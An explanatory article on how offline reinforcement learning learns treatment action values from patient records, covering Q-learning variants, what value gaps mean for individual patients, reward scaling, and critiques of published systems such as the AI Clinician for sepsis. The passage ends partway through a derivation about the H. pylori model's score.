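# Comparing treatments for one patient with learned action values

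## How action values are learned from patient records

Offline reinforcement learning is a set of statistical methods that use records of past decisions to improve a series of decisions. In medicine, the decisions are treatments, and the records come from hospitals, clinics and trials. Many of these methods calculate an action value, or Q-value, for each treatment open to a patient in a given condition. This number estimates how well such patients do in the long run, on average, if they receive that treatment now. Two action values for the same patient therefore seem to compare two treatments directly, but the quality of the comparison depends partly on the records and partly on how the analysts define doing well and what care they assume the patient will receive afterwards.

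### A hospital example

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is life support for patients whose lungs or heart are failing. A machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. Staff readjust the machine as the patient's condition changes, and each adjustment affects the patient's condition at the next one. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) learned action values for these adjustments from more than 6,000 hours of records from 78 children.

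The researchers divided each record into hours and described the child's *state* in each hour by average blood pressure, heart rate, blood gases, machine and ventilator settings, and how much each had changed since the previous hour. The *treatment*, or action, was a choice to raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls, such as the blood flow through the machine. The *reward* was a number of points for the hour. Physicians had set target ranges for eight measurements (an arterial pH between 7.30 and 7.45, for instance), and a child gained points when the readings moved towards those ranges and lost points when they moved away. A child also lost 5 points for the first abnormal assessment for neurological injury, lost between 5 and 10 if the injury persisted or worsened, and gained 5 for recovery.

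Adding up the rewards from the present hour onwards gives the *return*:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The ECMO study set it at 0.99 per hour, so a point earned a day later counts for 0.79 of a point now, and a point earned after 80 hours, the average length of a record, counts for 0.45. With a simpler reward of 1 for being alive at the end and 0 otherwise, and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of survival, but the study's discounted points can't be read directly as a chance of survival.

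A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a set of probabilities over treatments, to each patient state. The clinicians whose decisions are recorded also followed a policy of sorts, called the *behaviour policy*. Nobody wrote it down, and analysts usually have to estimate it from the data, as Tang and Wiens (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues estimated it by grouping hours with similar states and counting how often clinicians chose each action within a group.

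Most reinforcement learning treats the patient's course as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and treatment contain everything from the past that helps to predict what happens next. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, contrast this with settings in which the whole history may affect the next state and reward. The ECMO state includes a little history in the form of hour-to-hour changes. But two children with the same readings and the same recent trend count as the same case, even if one of them has been on the machine for three days longer.

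### What an action value assumes about later care

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return for a patient in state s who receives treatment a now and whose later treatments follow a policy π, called the *continuation policy*. Treatment a need not be the one π would choose in state s.

Q*(s, a) is the expected return for the same patient and the same treatment if every later decision is the best one available. "Best" here has a narrow meaning: the highest expected return among the treatments that the analysts allowed, given only the information in the state. Two equations show where the definitions part. Write s′ for the patient's next state and a′ for a treatment available then:

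Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ × (average of Q^π(s′, a′) over the treatments π would choose) ]

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ × (largest Q*(s′, a′) over all treatments) ]

Both kinds of action value start with the immediate reward. One then adds the average value of the next actions that a particular set of clinicians or rules would choose, while the other adds the highest value among the possible next actions.

Medical papers use "Q" both for a treatment's value when later care follows a stated strategy and for its value when later care is optimal, so the label alone doesn't identify the later care assumed in a score. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, say the letter stands for the "quality" of a treatment when optimal care follows, and Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it the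 same way. Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, first define Q for any stated strategy and then estimate the version with optimal later decisions.

The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected return when the present treatment and all later ones follow π. It equals the average of the action values over the treatments chosen under π. With optimal care throughout, the state value V*(s) equals the largest action value. The *advantage* of a treatment is its action value minus the state value. Under optimal care, the best treatment has an advantage of zero and every worse treatment has a negative advantage.

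The choice between two treatments depends only on the difference between their action values, called the value gap or, in statistics, the contrast function. Schulte and colleagues describe A-learning, a family of methods that model this difference directly and leave the rest of the action value unspecified. Errors in predicting how well sick patients do in general therefore affect the choice of treatment less.

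### Why medicine learns from fixed records

A program can learn a game by trying moves that turn out badly, but exploring treatments this way in a hospital would put patients at risk. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) call such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues consider even a prospective test of a new strategy ethically infeasible for children on ECMO, because the children's lives depend on the current standard of care. Pediatric ECMO is also rare, with only 2,394 runs recorded in an international registry in 2021.

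Researchers learn action values from records of treatments that clinicians have already given. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their models only on historical data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people. A record shows how a patient fared after one treatment but not how they would have fared after the alternatives, so the method has to estimate those outcomes from other patients. Where clinicians rarely gave a treatment to similar patients, its action value can contain a large extrapolation error.

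Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades under the name "dynamic treatment regimes." Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, defined such a regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, that tailor treatment to a patient's changing status. Wang and Tom credit Murphy and the epidemiologist James Robins with founding the field. Q-learning came from computer science, where Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989 for programs that learn by interacting with their surroundings, and statisticians adapted it to data that had already been collected.

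The preferred data come from sequential multiple-assignment randomized trials, which randomize each participant again at every decision point. Randomization guarantees that no hidden factor drives both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Schulte and colleagues stress that analysts of ordinary hospital records must assume this, because the data cannot verify it. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression* used Q-learning to reanalyse a two-stage randomized trial. With so few decisions, an analyst can fit a separate regression for each.

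### Backward Q-learning

The last treatment decision is the easiest to score, because no later decision complicates it. Backward Q-learning starts there. In the form that Yazzourh and Moodie give, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Regress the final outcome on the patient's history and the last treatment. The fitted regression gives the action values for the last decision.
2. For each patient in the records, compute the fitted value of every treatment available at that decision and keep the largest.
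3. Move back one decision. Add any reward observed in between to that largest value, and use the sum as the outcome in a new regression on the earlier history and treatment.
4. Repeat until the first decision has its action values.

The sum in the third step is called the *Bellman target*, or the pseudo-outcome in statistics. It replaces what happened to the patient later with an estimate of what would have happened under the best later treatment.

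A made-up example with two decisions shows the effect. Doctors can start with treatment A or treatment B. After B, 70% of patients survive regardless of later treatment. After A, half the patients improve, and 90% of those survive. For the other half, doctors then decide whether to give rescue therapy. Of these patients, 60% survive with it and 30% without it. Suppose the records cover 400 patients, doctors gave rescue therapy to half of those who did not improve after A, and neither treatment decision depended on how sick the patients were.

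| First treatment | Course | Later care | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Improved | No rescue needed | 100 | 90 |
| A | Did not improve | Rescue therapy | 50 | 30 |
| A | Did not improve | No rescue therapy | 50 | 15 |
| B | Any | Any | 200 | 140 |

Backward Q-learning begins with the 100 patients who did not improve on A. For them, rescue therapy has an action value of 0.60 and no rescue therapy has a value of 0.30. The larger value, 0.60, becomes the target for all 100, including the 50 who never received rescue therapy, of whom only 15 lived. The 100 patients who improved have a target of 0.90. The method then moves back to the first decision, where the average target after A is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, which is higher than B's value of 0.70.

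A plain count of survivors reverses the order, ranking B above A. Of the 200 patients who started on A, 135 lived, a survival rate of 0.675, compared with 0.70 for B. Both figures for A are correct, but they assume different use of rescue therapy. The higher one, Q*, is the value of A if every patient who fails to improve gets rescue therapy. The lower one, Q^π, is the value of A under the clinicians' policy π, which gives it half the time: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675.

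More generally, if a share p of the patients who need rescue therapy receive it, A scores 0.60 + 0.15p, which is higher than B's score only when p exceeds two thirds. So even with the same drugs and patients, a hospital should start patients on A if it can deliver rescue therapy reliably, but on B if it gives rescue therapy only half the time and cannot change that.

### From simple averages to regression

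Real patient histories contain too many variables for a table of averages, so the fitted values come from regression models. Wang and Tom work through a simulated set of 500 people with two treatment decisions and an outcome for which higher is better. Their regression for the second decision gives the rule to treat if a certain measurement is below 312. One person with a measurement of 331 was treated anyway and had an outcome of 898. The fitted value for that person under no treatment, the supposedly better choice, is 725, and the regression for the first decision uses this lower number.

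Wang and Tom give two reasons why better care can seem to produce a worse result. First, individual outcomes vary widely around the average for people with the same history, and the fitted value is an estimate of that average. Second, the regression model may have the wrong form.

The second source of error is hard to avoid. Even when a straight-line model describes the last decision perfectly, the target for the decision before it is the larger of two lines. This target can bend where the lines cross, and a straight-line model will fit it poorly. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) notes that these errors accumulate as the procedure moves back to the first stage. The scores for a newly admitted patient therefore depend on every model fitted for later decisions.

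Binary outcomes such as survival add a complication. *Q-learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Misclassified Binary Outcome* (2024) describes a version that uses logistic regression at the last stage. The target for the stage before is the log-odds of a good outcome under the best last treatment. Converting an average of log-odds back to a probability does not give the average probability. In the A and B example, averaging the log-odds of 0.90 and 0.60 and converting back gives 0.79, although 75% of patients would survive. If rescue therapy is given half the time, the same calculation gives 0.73, which would leave A ahead of B when it has actually fallen behind. Readers therefore need to know which scale the analysts averaged on before interpreting such a score as a survival rate.

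The method also applies to patients who arrive after the first decision, a case Schulte and colleagues consider. Even if these patients' earlier treatment was poor, the same rules remain optimal from that point on, provided the recorded history includes everything that influenced both their earlier treatment and their later course.

### Fitted Q iteration for long stays

An 80-hour ECMO record has about 80 decision points. A separate regression for each would have data from at most 78 children, and from fewer at later hours because some records end earlier. *Fitted Q iteration* instead pools the hours and learns one set of action values for all of them. It cuts the ECMO records into thousands of short pieces, each containing a state, the treatment, the reward that followed, and the next state. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named the method in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*.

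In the first round, a regression predicts the immediate reward from the state and treatment. In the second, the target for each piece is its reward plus γ times the largest first-round value in the next state, and a new regression fits these targets. The third round uses the second-round values in the same way. Each round reuses all the pieces, updates only the targets, and accounts for rewards one step further ahead. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, an early hospital application, Prasad and colleagues (2017) note that this reuse gets more from limited data than ordinary Q-learning, which updates its estimates from one transition at a time.

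The number of rounds determines how far into the future the action values count rewards. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues started from a regression on the immediate reward and ran ten further rounds, so their action values add up rewards over about eleven hours. The value of an adjustment on the first day therefore doesn't directly count a neurological injury on the third, even though a discount factor of 0.99 would still give that injury considerable weight. More rounds would include later rewards, but would also add more regressions built on the estimates of earlier ones. Ernst and colleagues suggest fixing the number of rounds in advance or stopping when the values barely change, but they warn that with some regression methods the values may never converge.

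### Choosing the continuation policy

Fitted Q iteration estimates Q* because it takes the largest next value in each round. A small change to the code makes it average the next values over the choices of one fixed policy instead, which estimates Q^π for that policy. This version is called fitted Q evaluation and is a standard tool for testing learned policies. In the A and B example, Q* is 0.75 and Q^π is 0.675.

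Some methods fall in between. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues set a minimum number of similar hours (5, 10 or 15) in which clinicians must have taken an action, because they distrust a maximum based on only a few cases. In the next state, actions below the minimum keep the probability that clinicians usually gave them, and the best action that meets the minimum gets the remaining probability. If rescue therapy had fallen below the minimum in the A and B example, A would have scored 0.675, less than B. The researchers also learned separate values for each of the four controls, so the score for raising blood flow reflects good later choices about blood flow but clinicians' customary choices about the other three.

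A continuation policy can also change over time. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) studies regimes that follow clinicians' observed decisions at first and switch to a learned rule once the record holds enough information. The reasoning is that doctors know things about a new patient that are not yet in the record. The paper cites a trial of computer-guided dosing to keep blood clotting within a target range. The computer arm came closer to the target than standard care did, and physicians chose the doses for the first three weeks for 79% of the patients in that arm. Because the comparison was with standard care, the result does not show how much the physicians' early dosing contributed.

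Clinicians using software that recommends treatments will rarely follow the continuation policy that Q* assumes. Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the care patients receive follows a joint policy of doctors and software. With the numbers above, ranking A first because rescue therapy can follow is right only if more than two thirds of the patients who need rescue therapy receive it.

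## What a value gap says about one patient

In the two-treatment example, A has an action value of 0.75 and B has a value of 0.70. Suppose both values are exactly right and the patient will get the later care assumed in calculating them. The gap of 0.05 then means that if 100 patients in this recorded state all started on A, about five more would survive than if they all started on B. The gap doesn't show how many of the 100 would have a different outcome on the other treatment, or whether the patient being treated is one of them.

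### An average over similar patients

Statisticians write such comparisons with *potential outcomes*. Let Y(A) be the return a patient would have after starting on A, and Y(B) the return the same patient would have after starting on B, with the same continuation policy in both cases. The value gap is

Q(s, A) − Q(s, B) = E[ Y(A) − Y(B) | state = s ]

For a single decision, the right-hand side is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the average gain or loss from changing the treatment of everyone who shares certain characteristics. For long series of decisions, *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q^π equals an average of potential outcomes under the usual assumptions of causal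 inference. One of these assumptions is that no unrecorded factor, such as hidden severity, affects both treatment and outcome.

Who counts as a similar patient depends on what the analysts include in the state. Suppose a blood test splits the patients in the example into two equal groups. In one group, 95% survive with A and 60% with B. In the other, 55% survive with A and 80% with B. An analyst without the test correctly reports a gap of 0.05 for everyone, while an analyst with the test correctly reports 0.35 for half the patients and −0.25 for the rest. Giving each group its better treatment, instead of giving everyone A, would raise survival from 75% to 87.5%.

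A very detailed state creates a different problem. Gutman and colleagues note that when many characteristics are recorded, each patient's combination is usually unique. The records then contain no group of matching patients to average over, so the action value is a model's estimate for a hypothetical group.

### How many patients A could harm

Each patient starts on one treatment, so nobody ever observes both Y(A) and Y(B). Survival of 75% with A and 70% with B fits many different populations. Here are three of them:

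| What would happen to the patient | No one harmed by A | Outcomes independent | Most harmed by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with either treatment | 70% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Survives only with A | 5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Survives only with B | 0% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Dies with either treatment | 25% | 7.5% | 0% |

Let h be the share of patients who would die with A but survive with B. Since 70% survive with B, a share of 0.70 − h would survive with either treatment. Since 75% survive with A, a share of 0.05 + h would survive only with A, and the remaining 0.25 − h would die with either. No share can be negative, so h is between 0 and 0.25, and the share who would survive only with A is between 0.05 and 0.30.

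*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the general version of these bounds and calls h the "fraction negatively affected." The upper bound on h is calculated by taking the smaller of survival with B and mortality with A for each kind of patient, then averaging. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the version without patient characteristics to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

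More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. Kallus proves that the data determine h only if, for practically every kind of patient, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two treatments. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "a most unusual state of affairs." Better measurements can narrow the range, however. With the blood test, survival in the second group drops from 80% with B to 55% with A, so A must harm at least a quarter of that group and at least 12.5% of all patients, while the upper limit stays at 25%.

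People often mistake the gap for the share of patients who benefit. *Personal perils* (Senn, 2018) traces one such mistake to a trial of two drugs for erosive oesophagitis. After eight weeks, 92.1% of patients had healed on esomeprazole and 87.3% on pantoprazole. A meta-analysis that included this trial put the difference at 4%, and a commentary in *Nature* took this to mean that esomeprazole helps 1 in 25 of the people who take it. But the trial's figures fit two very different possibilities. It could be that 4.8% of patients heal only on esomeprazole and nobody heals only on pantoprazole. It could also be that 12.7% heal only on esomeprazole and 7.9% only on pantoprazole, in which case a doctor who could tell these patients apart would heal everyone. In a comment on Senn's article, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland pointed out that such figures give only the minimum share of patients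 who benefit. By the same reasoning, A helps at least one patient in 20, and possibly as many as six.

### Fixed responders or changing luck

In the table, each patient's response is fixed, though the doctor can't see it. In reality, a patient's response may vary from one occasion to the next. In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), Senn imagines a drug that works for 700 of 1,000 patients who each try it once. The drug might always work for 70% of the patients and never for the rest, or it might work 70% of the time for every patient.

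Doctors can separate these possibilities only by giving the same patient each treatment more than once. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial that gave 71 patients two different doses of one drug. Eight responded to the lower dose but not to the higher one, which makes little pharmacological sense if response is a stable trait. Senn attributes this to response varying from one occasion to the next. Doctors can repeat treatments in this way for asthma or migraine, but not when the outcome being measured is death.

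Some indirect evidence suggests that patients' responses to treatment differ less than people assume. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared the spread of outcomes between the arms of randomized trials. If a treatment helped some patients a great deal and others not at all, outcomes would usually vary more among those who received it. In most trials, the spread was about the same or smaller among treated patients. This is not conclusive, because a treatment that mainly helps the sickest patients also brings outcomes closer together.

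When outcomes are partly random, a patient can also be "harmed" by the treatment that gave them the better odds. Suppose every patient has a 75% chance of surviving with A and a 70% chance with B, and the rest is luck. If the luck under one treatment is independent of the luck under the other, 17.5% of patients would die with A and survive with B, as in the middle column of the table. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study models in which outcomes stay partly random even after every cause is fixed. If unrecorded causes exist but A never gives any patient a lower chance of survival than B, their formula puts the share harmed at no more than about 18%, instead of 25%. Data can sometimes refute this assumption about A but cannot confirm it.

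### Whether the average should decide

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that population data can reveal something about individual responses and that this should affect treatment decisions. In their example, 49% of patients in a trial recover with treatment and 21% without it. From the trial alone, the share of patients harmed by treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. For men, adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment gives exact figures, with 49% helped and 21% harmed. A doctor who counts a harm three times as heavily as a benefit would withhold the treatment from men, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21.

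Dawid and Senn find this hard to defend ethically. If doctors withhold treatment from a large group of such men, 21% recover instead of 49%. Choosing the treatment with the higher average recovery rate among patients who share the known characteristics produces at least as many recoveries as any other rule that uses only those characteristics.

The added records are still useful, however. Among the men who chose treatment, 70% recovered, and none would have recovered without it. Among those who declined, 70% also recovered, and none would have recovered with it. If a doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows his answer, 70% recover. The man's preference therefore belongs in the state, and once it is included, the ordinary average gives the right decision. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"*,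 prove more generally that when both approaches use the same information, they always agree on whether the data reveal harm. Dawid and Senn doubt that the method would often work in practice, because it requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of patient.

A doctor may still weigh causing a death differently from failing to prevent one. But doing so requires a default treatment, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, and there may be no obvious default when both treatments are active. Switching to A harms between 0% and 25% of patients if B is the default, while switching to B harms between 5% and 30% if A is the default.

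Watson and Beckers show that a harm-averse doctor can sometimes decide without knowing exactly what share of patients the treatment harms. If harm gets triple weight, treatment in the 49% versus 21% trial is justified when it harms fewer than 14%. In one version of the example, the trial and records together are consistent with harm to up to 16%, so the question stays open, but assuming that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery cuts that limit to 11.5%, below the 14% threshold. For A against B, the same rule requires a share below 2.5%, and 25% and 18% are both far above that. A five-point gap therefore settles the choice for a doctor who wants the most survivors, but not for one who gives harm triple weight.

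### How rewards set the units

When survival is the only outcome, everyone agrees which result is better, but graded outcomes need points, and the choice of points can decide how the treatments rank. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. The three scales below all keep that ranking. Scale 1 assigns 1 to 6 points, scale 2 assigns 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and scale 3 assigns 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10.

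| Option | Outcomes | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent disease | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics rank first on scale 2 and last on scale 3, although the patients and drugs are the same. We could drop the points and ask only which option is likelier to leave a patient better off, but that does not solve the problem. Sawant and Stensrud show that, by this comparison, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, and no treatment does better than weak antibiotics. This ranking is circular, which cannot happen with average scores because each option has a single number.

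Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every gap by 10 but keeps the order the same. Adding the same amount to every patient's total return changes neither the order nor the gaps. But adding a constant to every *hourly* reward can change the order when treatments affect how long the record runs. For example, if one treatment earns 10 points over 20 hours and another earns 12 points over 10 hours, without discounting, the second ranks higher. An extra point per hour raises the totals to 30 and 22, so the first then ranks higher.

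A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of survival only if the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting. If the reward for death is -1, a score of 0.9 means a 95% chance, and the scores for A and B change from 0.75 and 0.70 to 0.50 and 0.40. The gap between them doubles, but it still represents a difference of five survivors per 100 patients.

When a reward combines several outcomes, a value gap can't be translated into a difference in any one of them. In the ECMO study, where a first abnormal neurological assessment subtracts 5 points, a gap of 0.5 could mean roughly one fewer such assessment for every ten children, or slightly better blood gases for all of them.

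### Order, gap and prognosis

A reader can take three different things from a pair of scores, and some require more of the numbers than others.

| Reading | With 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B | Remains correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A gives better results on average | both scores are off by the same amount, or the units are unknown |
| Size of the gap | A saves five more patients in 100 | both scores are off by the same amount |
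| Absolute prognosis | 75 in 100 survive with A | neither score is off |

The order of the values is enough to pick a treatment when the reward covers everything that matters. If the analysts left A's higher cost or side effects out of the reward, the doctor and patient need the size of the gap to judge whether A is worth it. Two patients with the same gap may then reasonably choose differently.

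The gap also matters when a treatment is scarce. Suppose one patient's chance of survival is 95% with a drug and 93% without it, while another's is 40% with it and 30% without. The first patient has the higher score on the drug, but the second gains five times as much from it. Dawid and Senn show that giving the drug to the patients with the largest gaps produces the most recoveries. But a family asking what to expect needs the absolute prognosis.

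A value is also least likely to carry over from one group of patients to another when it is read as a prognosis. Dawid and Senn cite an osteoarthritis trial whose two halves followed nearly identical protocols at different centres, yet patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves. They argue that the direction of an effect, or the ranking of patients by how much they gain, may still hold where the exact size of the effect does not.

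Applying a gap to a different group of patients requires choosing whether to keep the absolute or the relative difference the same. In the example, 30% of patients die with B and 25% die with A. Suppose a hospital treats sicker patients, of whom 60% die with B. With A, 55% will die if it again saves five in 100 patients, or 50% if it again prevents one death in six. A is better either way, but the gap is twice as large in the second case.

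## How published systems score treatments

Three published systems produce scores that differ in scale and in the later care they assume. The AI Clinician and R-LLMC score drug doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The *H. pylori* AI-clinician scores courses of drugs used to treat *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer.

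| | AI Clinician (2018) | *H. pylori* AI-clinician (2025) | R-LLMC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient state | One of 750 groups, based on 48 variables | 77 yes-or-no variables | 20 variables |
| Treatments | 25 dose combinations, every four hours | 23 drug courses, chosen once | 25 dose combinations, every four hours |
| Later care assumed | The best available | None | Clinicians' better choices |
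| Range of scores | −100 to 100 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Use of the score | Recommends the highest | Recommends the highest | Ranks up to eight treatments that a language model proposes |

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals.

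The researchers cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other readings into 750 states. The researchers divided the non-zero doses of each drug into four ranges containing equal numbers of doses. With zero as a fifth option for each drug, the two drugs give 25 possible treatments.

With so few states and treatments, the researchers could count instead of fitting a regression. For each state and treatment, they counted how often patients moved to each other state, and they left out moves that occurred fewer than five times. The resulting frequencies form a model of how patients progress. *Policy iteration* then searches this model for the best treatments:

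1. Start with a random policy.
2. Calculate the action value of every treatment in every state, assuming that the current policy continues afterwards.
3. In each state, switch to the treatment with the highest value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the policy stops changing.

The final scores are the optimal action values, Q*, for the model. The reward at the end of each record was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and -100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

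Komorowski's team repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on held-out Boston patients. This policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients at the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The policy's estimated value at those hospitals was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

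*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough way to convert such values into death rates. If records last T steps on average, the value is about 100 × γᵀ × (share who survive − share who die). The Boston records averaged about 14 steps. At that length, 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died at the test hospitals. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. It is hard to believe that different doses of two drugs could prevent about nine in ten deaths from sepsis.

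### The dispute over its estimated value

In the AI Clinician's own evaluation, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or its evaluation.

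The evaluation used importance sampling, which gives a record more weight the more closely the clinicians' treatments match the policy under test. The records that match the no-drug policy come from patients who needed no drugs, who were the least sick. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's high value, because that policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians did.

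The reply deals with a bias towards untreated patients, but a high value can also come from a few unusual records. Gottesman's team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, studied a similar policy learned from the Boston data. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received the treatment it recommended at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients at every step. The AI Clinician's evaluation kept every record by giving the policy a 1% chance of not following its own recommendation, but each mismatch still usually reduces a record's weight sharply.

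Jeter's team also built its own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. In one patient, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while this version advised no treatment. Komorowski's team objected that the patients and the model were different and that a single case proves little. The objection is fair, and the case is better evidence of what such methods can do than of how the published policy behaves.

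The developers added that their policy avoids treatments that clinicians almost never chose. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, they had given it 5% of the time or less.

A more serious problem for an individual patient is that the recommendation can depend on how the algorithm happens to group the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their data into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated this from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. These experiments used fewer groups than the AI Clinician did, so the percentages may not carry over to it. But two policies with similar average values can still recommend different doses for the same patient.

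In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used it as the basis for a tool shown to clinicians.

### Outcomes when doctors agree with the recommendation

As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that mortality at the test hospitals was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the doses moved further away in either direction.

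Gottesman's team drew the same graph for their own learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anyone. All three gave a U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. With the no-treatment policy, the distance from the recommended dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance. The learned policy gave nearly the same curve because most vasopressor doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so the doses it recommended outside the top range were close to zero on the scale of the graph.

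Agreement can be very misleading. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate of severely ill patients from 60% to 50% and makes no difference to mildly ill patients, 10% of whom die. Suppose also that doctors give it to most severely ill patients but few mildly ill ones.

| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mildly ill | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 severely ill | 80 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
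| All 200 | 90 | 41 (46%) | 110 | 21 (19%) |

If a system recommends the drug to nobody, doctors agree with it whenever they withhold the drug. Among those patients, 19% died, compared with 46% of the patients who received the drug. The system therefore looks excellent, but following it would have led to eight more deaths among the 80 severely ill patients who received the drug.

The AI Clinician's curves had other weaknesses. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that giving 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston data but with no visible difference at the other hospitals. The developers replied that the Boston test set was much smaller and that trials had not settled whether restricting fluid is harmful. They also conceded that averaging the differences between given and recommended doses over a patient's stay can hide mistakes. For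 example, a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having received exactly the recommended dose.

### The *H. pylori* AI-clinician

In *H. pylori* treatment, the doctor chooses a course of drugs, and a later test shows whether it cleared the infection. Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*, used a European registry of these treatments. They kept patients who were on their first treatment and had completed it, then dropped any treatment with fewer than 500 examples. This left 38,049 patients and 23 treatments, which differed in their drugs, doses and length.

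A neural network takes 77 yes-or-no variables, covering factors such as age group, region, allergies and other medication, and gives each treatment a score. The reward is 1 if the treatment clears the infection and −1 if it fails. The training target is this observed reward, with no value added for a next state, so the "Q score" is in effect a predicted outcome. It doesn't account for side effects or for how well a second treatment would work if the first failed.

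Even so, the score is not a probability of success. The network's loss function charges half the squared error for errors below 1 and the size of the error minus one half for larger ones. Suppose a treatment works with probability p, where p is more than one half. A score q between 0 and 1 misses a success by 1 − q and a failure by 1 + q. The average penalty is lowest when p(1 − q) = 1 − p, which gives

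q = 2 − 1/p

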